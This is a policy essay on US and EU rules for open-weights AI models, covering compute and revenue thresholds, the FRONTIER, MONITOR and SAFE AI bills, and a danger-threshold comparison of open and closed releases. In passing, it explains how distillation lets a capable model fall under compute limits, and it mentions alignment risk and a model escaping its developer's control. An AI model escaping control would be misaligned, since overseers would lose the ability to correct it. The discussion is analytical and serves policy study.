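Legislators and officials have repeatedly written security rules that stop applying once weights are published. The three state laws and the EU's Code work this way, and the Diffusion rule exempted published weights even while it controlled closed ones. The White House took a similar approach in August 2026 with a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models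 once developers have released them.

Politicians have also tried hardest to restrict open models where there is no general security duty. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and the European duty has applied since August 2025, and neither has led to a ban on open releases. The proposals to restrict Chinese models came from the US federal government, which has no general statute requiring companies to secure their weights. This comparison has limited value, because the federal government controls foreign trade and states do not, so it would be the likelier source of such proposals anyway. The laws are also very new, with two of the three state laws not yet in force, and security rules could take years to lead to bans.

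A better objection is that the rules stop at publication because supporters of open models fought for this. Legislators narrowed SB 1047's shutdown duty after open developers complained, and the White House backed off in July after more than 70 organisations signed a letter. If these groups had trusted the government and stayed quiet, the record might be much worse. Fear of a ban is part of the reason there isn't one, so supporters of open models would be mistaken to stop reading the drafts.

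Exempting open models can also create pressure to end the exemption. Closed developers have to pay for security and submit to reviews that their open competitors avoid. Some experts told Axios that the August framework could give Chinese developers an advantage for this reason. Companies often ask the government to impose their own burdens on rivals, and this is probably the most realistic way for a security rule to lead to a restriction on open models. The burden would have to be large, though, because a developer that would guard its weights anyway for commercial reasons loses little when its competitors are exempt.

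The framework's wording also leaves room for restrictions before release, because it protects open models only afterward. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, before the framework existed, another American developer agreed to a government request to give its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Officials could ask the same of a company about to publish its weights, again without any weight security rule. A closed developer can start with twenty customers and add more later, but an open developer would have to postpone the release, and a postponement with no end date would amount to a ban on that model.

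The evidence that weight security rules lead to bans is weak, because in none of the three episodes did an existing security rule cause the restriction or make it noticeably easier. Much stronger evidence supports a different fear, that the federal government can restrict a model suddenly, under old powers and on the basis of disputed facts. Blocking a law like SB 53 would not prevent that. Supporters of open models would get more protection from a statute that specifies when the government may stop a release, who must review the decision and how quickly.

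The original fear would be much more convincing if a legislature extended a security duty to weights that a developer had already published, or if Commerce sent an "is informed" letter to an American company just before an open release. If officials justified either step by citing a security law already in force, supporters of open models would have the precedent they currently lack.

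## Whether capability thresholds can keep both camps in agreement

A capability threshold is a compromise between people who want strict security and people who want open models. Developers of a few very capable models take on heavy obligations, and everyone else can publish as they like. In July 2026 both sides publicly accepted much of this compromise. It has put little burden on open developers so far, because the state laws do not stop anyone from publishing a model. The burden will grow as their models improve, especially if Congress gives the government power to block releases.

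### Who falls below the state limits

California, New York and Illinois use two fixed thresholds. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and its developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large developers must write a safety framework, so only they have to secure their unreleased weights. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft from June 2026 that largely copied these duties.

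Revenue is a poor measure of open developers because they give their main product away. A start-up could raise $2 billion, train a frontier model and earn very little from it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, is meant to cover such companies by counting spending too. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. The table illustrates the difference with hypothetical developers. The start-up and the laboratory have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion over three years.

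| Open developer | Under the three state laws | Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| University group, model trained with 10^24 operations | No duties | No duties |
| Start-up, $120 million in revenue over three years | Lighter duties only | Safety framework, weight security and a yearly audit |
| Donor-funded laboratory, $10 million in revenue over three years | Lighter duties only | Lighter duties only |
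| Large technology company, small model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations | No duties for that model | No duties for that model |

The laboratory has no security duty anywhere, though its weights are worth as much to a thief as the start-up's. This does little harm if the laboratory soon publishes the model. It matters if test results lead the laboratory to keep the model private, because the most dangerous weights would then have the least legal protection.

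The July text also has a top tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. These companies must hire a licensed outside body to assess their risk management continuously and report at least every six months. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Representative Franklin, one of the sponsors, as saying the bill is aimed at a handful of companies, not start-ups. Financial thresholds protect start-ups, but they do not measure what a model can do. A well-funded open developer with modest sales could publish the world's most capable model without entering the top tier.

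### How a distilled model stays under a compute limit

The last row of the table is the easiest way around a compute threshold. Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

A closed model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens of text, needs about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the limit. Suppose its developer distils it into a model with 100 billion parameters, using 20 trillion tokens that include many of the larger model's answers. Training the smaller model takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 12% of the limit. The state laws count the operations a developer uses to train and modify a model, but none of the operations used for the model it was distilled from. The abandoned Diffusion rule did count some of those.

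The smaller model would be worse than the larger one at many things. It might still be better at hacking than an older model that took ten times as much compute, and it would be much easier for a petty criminal to run.

Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit, even without distillation. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 6.25 × 10^24 after 32 months. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to keep the limits aimed at models that pose catastrophic risk and to take better methods into account, but the official may only raise the limits. This protects ordinary developers from being covered as computing gets cheaper, but it leaves the official no way to cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

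Legislators have had political reasons to prefer limits that place few demands on most developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Compute limits are among the modest provisions. They have kept supporters of open models reasonably content because they rarely apply to those models, but this does not settle what should happen when they do.

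### What the two sides agreed on in July 2026

In an open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reject prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also worry that attackers can breach closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If most of the economy depends on a few closed providers, each becomes a single point of failure.

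The worry about breaches is a reason to guard closed weights well, and nothing in the letter opposes weight security requirements. The word "premature" implies that some restrictions might be timely. The signatories do not say which, though they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that standard would rule out blocking a model before release, since nobody has yet had a chance to misuse it. But the more than 270 organisations that signed probably do not all read it strictly. OpenAI, for example, signed the letter, and its own framework would keep it from publishing a model at its High threshold without safeguards that survive modification.

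Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and help competition in at least some uses. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, tested before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks (an alignment risk is that a model won't reliably do what its developers intend). Less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia", would be entirely exempt. He thought this was already close to a consensus.

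That exemption conflates a model's capability with the kind of organisation that built it. A start-up that distils a strong closed model may produce quite a capable model, and a university may one day train a dangerous biology model on a small budget. Amodei's argument requires a test based on capability. If legislators based the exemption on whether the developer is a start-up or university, they would repeat the weakness of the revenue limits.

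Masnick sees the reply as an attempt by Anthropic, which has never released an open-weights model, to hold back its competitors. He expects open models to become the hidden foundation for much future software, as the Linux operating system did for the internet, and argues that any American restriction would ensure that people build on foreign models instead. His strongest point concerns distillation. The two sides want different things from the targeted legal and commercial remedies that the letter called for and Amodei endorsed. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and object only to unlawful uses, whereas Anthropic wants a crackdown on what it calls industrial-scale operations. A law could satisfy one side or the other depending on how much copying it allowed.

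Groups campaigning for stricter safety rules have not made open models a target either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent Senate leaders their minimum demands. Their letter asks for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws, and does not mention open weights.

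Almost nobody in this dispute publicly wants a ban on open models as a category, and almost nobody wants to regulate weak ones. The two camps have not agreed on what to do when a developer wants to publish a capable model that fails the test. Anthropic would base the decision on the test results, while the letter's signatories do not address the question.

### Why one test has different results for open and closed models

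Anthropic's proposal treats open and closed models alike, but a fair test would still block more open releases. Let d be how dangerous a model is with its safeguards removed, s the reduction in danger that safeguards on the company's own servers achieve, and T the most danger the regulator will tolerate. A closed model passes if

d − s ≤ T.

Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, so it passes only if d ≤ T. The two sides will fight over the models in between, where

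T < d ≤ T + s.

Suppose the danger limit T is 10 and safeguards on a hosted model reduce its danger by s = 15, on an arbitrary scale. A model with a danger of 8 passes as either a service or a download, and one with a danger of 30 fails as both. A model with a danger of 20 passes as a service but fails as a download. If closed developers then improve their safeguards until s is 25, they can also sell access to the model with a danger of 30, while the limit for open models stays at 10. Better safeguards for closed models therefore widen the range of models that only closed developers may release. Open developers gain only from safeguards that survive modification, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

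The closed developer's advantage depends on keeping its weights secure. If a thief could easily take the weights, the safeguards on the company's servers would offer much less protection, and the regulator would have to judge the closed model almost as if it were open. A company that wants credit for its safeguards should therefore have to show that its weights are hard to steal.

Open developers will see a rule that lets Anthropic sell access to capabilities that others may not release openly. People worried about misuse will answer that downloadable weights are more dangerous than paid access. Both are right, and better drafting cannot remove the difference. Legislators can still choose how much danger to tolerate, who must prove what when tests are inconclusive, and whether to treat a model more leniently if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

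### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act settles some of these questions. Like the state laws, it requires a large developer's framework to cover weight security, but it protects "nonpublic" weights where the state laws use "unreleased". "Nonpublic" is the better term because a closed model's weights are plainly nonpublic even after launch, so nobody needs to work out whether selling access to a model releases it. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks, including their security provisions, whereas the states leave the content almost entirely to the developer.

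The bill would require the theft of weights to be reported within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap in the state laws. But the reporting duty leaves out the word "nonpublic", so it could also cover users who remove an open model's safeguards in breach of its licence. Because no injury is required, this could produce many reports of minor incidents. Adding "nonpublic" to the definition would fix this.

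Publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that has sold a closed model and then decides to publish its weights would have to report on the risks again. This is sensible because an assessment that relied on the company's monitoring and account checks no longer applies to downloaded weights. The company only has to publish the report, so the requirement does not stop the release.

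The bill is less clear about people who modify someone else's model, because its compute limit counts the original training run as well as later changes. Suppose a start-up spends 10^24 operations fine-tuning a published model that took 3 × 10^26 to train. If the original run counts towards the start-up's total, the start-up is a frontier developer and must publish a report on its version. The better reading is that only the start-up's own compute counts, since otherwise a hobbyist adapting a large open model would have the same duty.

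For the largest developers, the outside assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This helps open developers, who can count the benefits to hospitals and small companies that would use a download but not a service. The definition of catastrophic risk helps them less, because it excludes information already public in a similar form only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook to excuse its model's answers, but not Kimi K3. Another part of the definition covers only help with weapons "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a downloadable model provides is public. The requirement for a source other than a foundation model suggests that the drafters did not intend this reading. Congress should settle the point, because American open developers will raise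 it whenever a Chinese model is as good as theirs.

The July bill provided for emergency orders. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, deliberately violating one could lead to up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. An order would be useful against an open model only if issued before the model's release.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined it.

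### The other proposals before Congress

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act differ in who tests a model and what must happen before its release. Anthropic has also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Power over a release | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models | Stronger ones stay in force |
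| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first | Stronger ones stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | Stronger ones stay in force |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court can block a model at the Commerce Department's request | Some no longer apply |

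The MONITOR Act is the hardest of these for supporters of open models to accept. Hashim and colleagues' account of it does not mention open weights, but a general duty to get approval would cover releasing weights as well as offering a hosted model, unless the Act made an exception. A regulator can approve a closed model on conditions and tighten them later, but it gets only one decision on an open model. Officials will probably be slow to approve open releases, because they will be blamed for whatever follows a wrong approval, while few people will notice the benefits lost through a wrong refusal. A deadline for decisions would help, particularly if the developer could publish when the regulator missed it, though people worried about misuse would dislike that.

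The SAFE AI Act would require a model to meet government standards before its developer used it internally or released it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

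Jacob Robinson has charged that the SAFE draft would end open models. That overstates the provisions that its sponsors or Hashim and colleagues describe, none of which forbids publishing weights. But two of them could still end open models at the frontier. First, if the government's standards required developers to monitor users or to be able to switch a model off, no open model could meet them. The early draft of SB 1047 had the same problem. Second, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A closed developer can limit that liability by monitoring its service, but an open developer would be liable for copies that strangers run and perhaps alter, and few companies could insure against that. Robinson's charge would be largely right if the liability extended to modified copies, and largely wrong if it ended once someone else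 had substantially changed the model.

The limits on growth could weaken the case for security. If they slowed American closed developers but not Chinese open ones, open models would be less far behind closed ones, and each set of closed weights would be worth protecting for less time.

Anthropic's draft is the most restrained. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that a court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider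 the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim calls the draft weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, but praises its provisions on company security.

Going to court first suits a closed model, because a judge who rules after the launch can still have the model switched off. With an open model, even if the Commerce Department learned of a dangerous release a week beforehand, the developer could publish while the two sides were still filing papers, and the order would come too late. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because the worst misuse of an open model might come only after someone has spent months fine-tuning it. This would be an odd law for Anthropic to write if it wanted to eliminate its open competitors, as its critics suspect. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from a government that had already acted against it. Anthropic has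 promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

Senate negotiators were discussing another approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a proposal that would require companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The rules would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters said Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had such models in the United States. If coverage depends on being among the best, open models that trail the leaders will stay exempt however capable they become. That would please supporters of open models for years, but it would also exempt a dangerous model whenever a few closed ones were better.

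### Exempting open models or rewarding their release

The White House has gone furthest towards exempting open models, with its voluntary August framework for reviewing closed ones. It has since asked more of frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given these developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act as effectively writing the administration's current approach into law.

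Exempting all open models is simple and would satisfy nearly everyone who signed the July letter. But it classifies models by how they are distributed rather than what they can do, so it leaves unresolved what to do about a model that fails a test. It would also let a closed developer whose model is in trouble with reviewers avoid the requirements by publishing the weights. A large company is unlikely to do this with its most valuable product, but a smaller one that had fallen behind and wanted attention might.

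Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade instead. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Companies that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weights models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers now start with Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so developers can't plan around the next one.

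This is the only one of these proposals that gives supporters of open models something new, since the others at best leave them no worse off. It also makes closed weights safer, because companies could share what they know about attackers. A government could adopt it without deciding whether openness or security matters more.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "capable". The best Chinese open models were about three months behind the leading closed models in December 2026. An American company that published only year-old models would pass most evaluations easily, but developers would have little reason to use them when they could download something better from Moonshot. To compete, the scheduled releases would have to be close to the frontier, where models are most likely to fail the evaluations. A company might then keep its antitrust protection while evaluators rejected one release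 after another. The agreement would need to say what the company must release instead, perhaps a smaller model or a version without the dangerous knowledge.

### What happens as open models approach the limit

The hard case could come soon. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, an open model with the abilities of Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September, could appear around March or April 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, an open model as good at hacking as Astra would probably have been public for more than a year before the new standards applied.

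That model would most likely be Chinese, and an American testing rule could not stop its release. An American company with a similar model would ask to publish too. Refusing permission would prevent little additional misuse and would leave the market for open models to China. Granting it would let foreign developers decide how much danger Americans accept. Amodei says that testing has to be global to be effective, and he hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which also threaten its own population. An agreement on hacking seems much less likely, because governments use the same abilities for spying.

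People who now support the same rules would disagree about such a request. Those who want security to stop criminals would refuse it, at least for biology, where another source of help could still matter. Those who want security to stay ahead of China might well approve it, because the capability is already available elsewhere and an American alternative would be useful abroad. Among the companies that signed the July letter, those that sell chips and hosting gain from every open release, while OpenAI and Google would lose some customers to a free model nearly as good as their own. OpenAI and Google can oppose a ban on all open models with little risk to their business, but they would risk much more by fighting for the release of one particular dangerous model.

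A threshold is most likely to survive this if it measures dangerous abilities directly and exempts every model below it, whoever the developer is. Testers should examine the version that an attacker could make from the published weights. Any block on a release should come before publication and expire after a short time, say 60 days, unless the government persuades a court to extend it. This combines the advance testing from the SAFE AI Act with the independent judge from Anthropic's draft, in an order that works for weights that can't be recalled. A developer whose model failed could return with a filtered version, or wait until defenders had fixed the flaws that the model could exploit.

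Delaying release would help less against biological weapons, because defences could take years. If a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, its developer might have to withhold the weights indefinitely, and an exemption for weaker models would not apply. Some supporters of open models would accept that, as Meta and OpenAI did in their own frameworks, but others would stop supporting the compromise.
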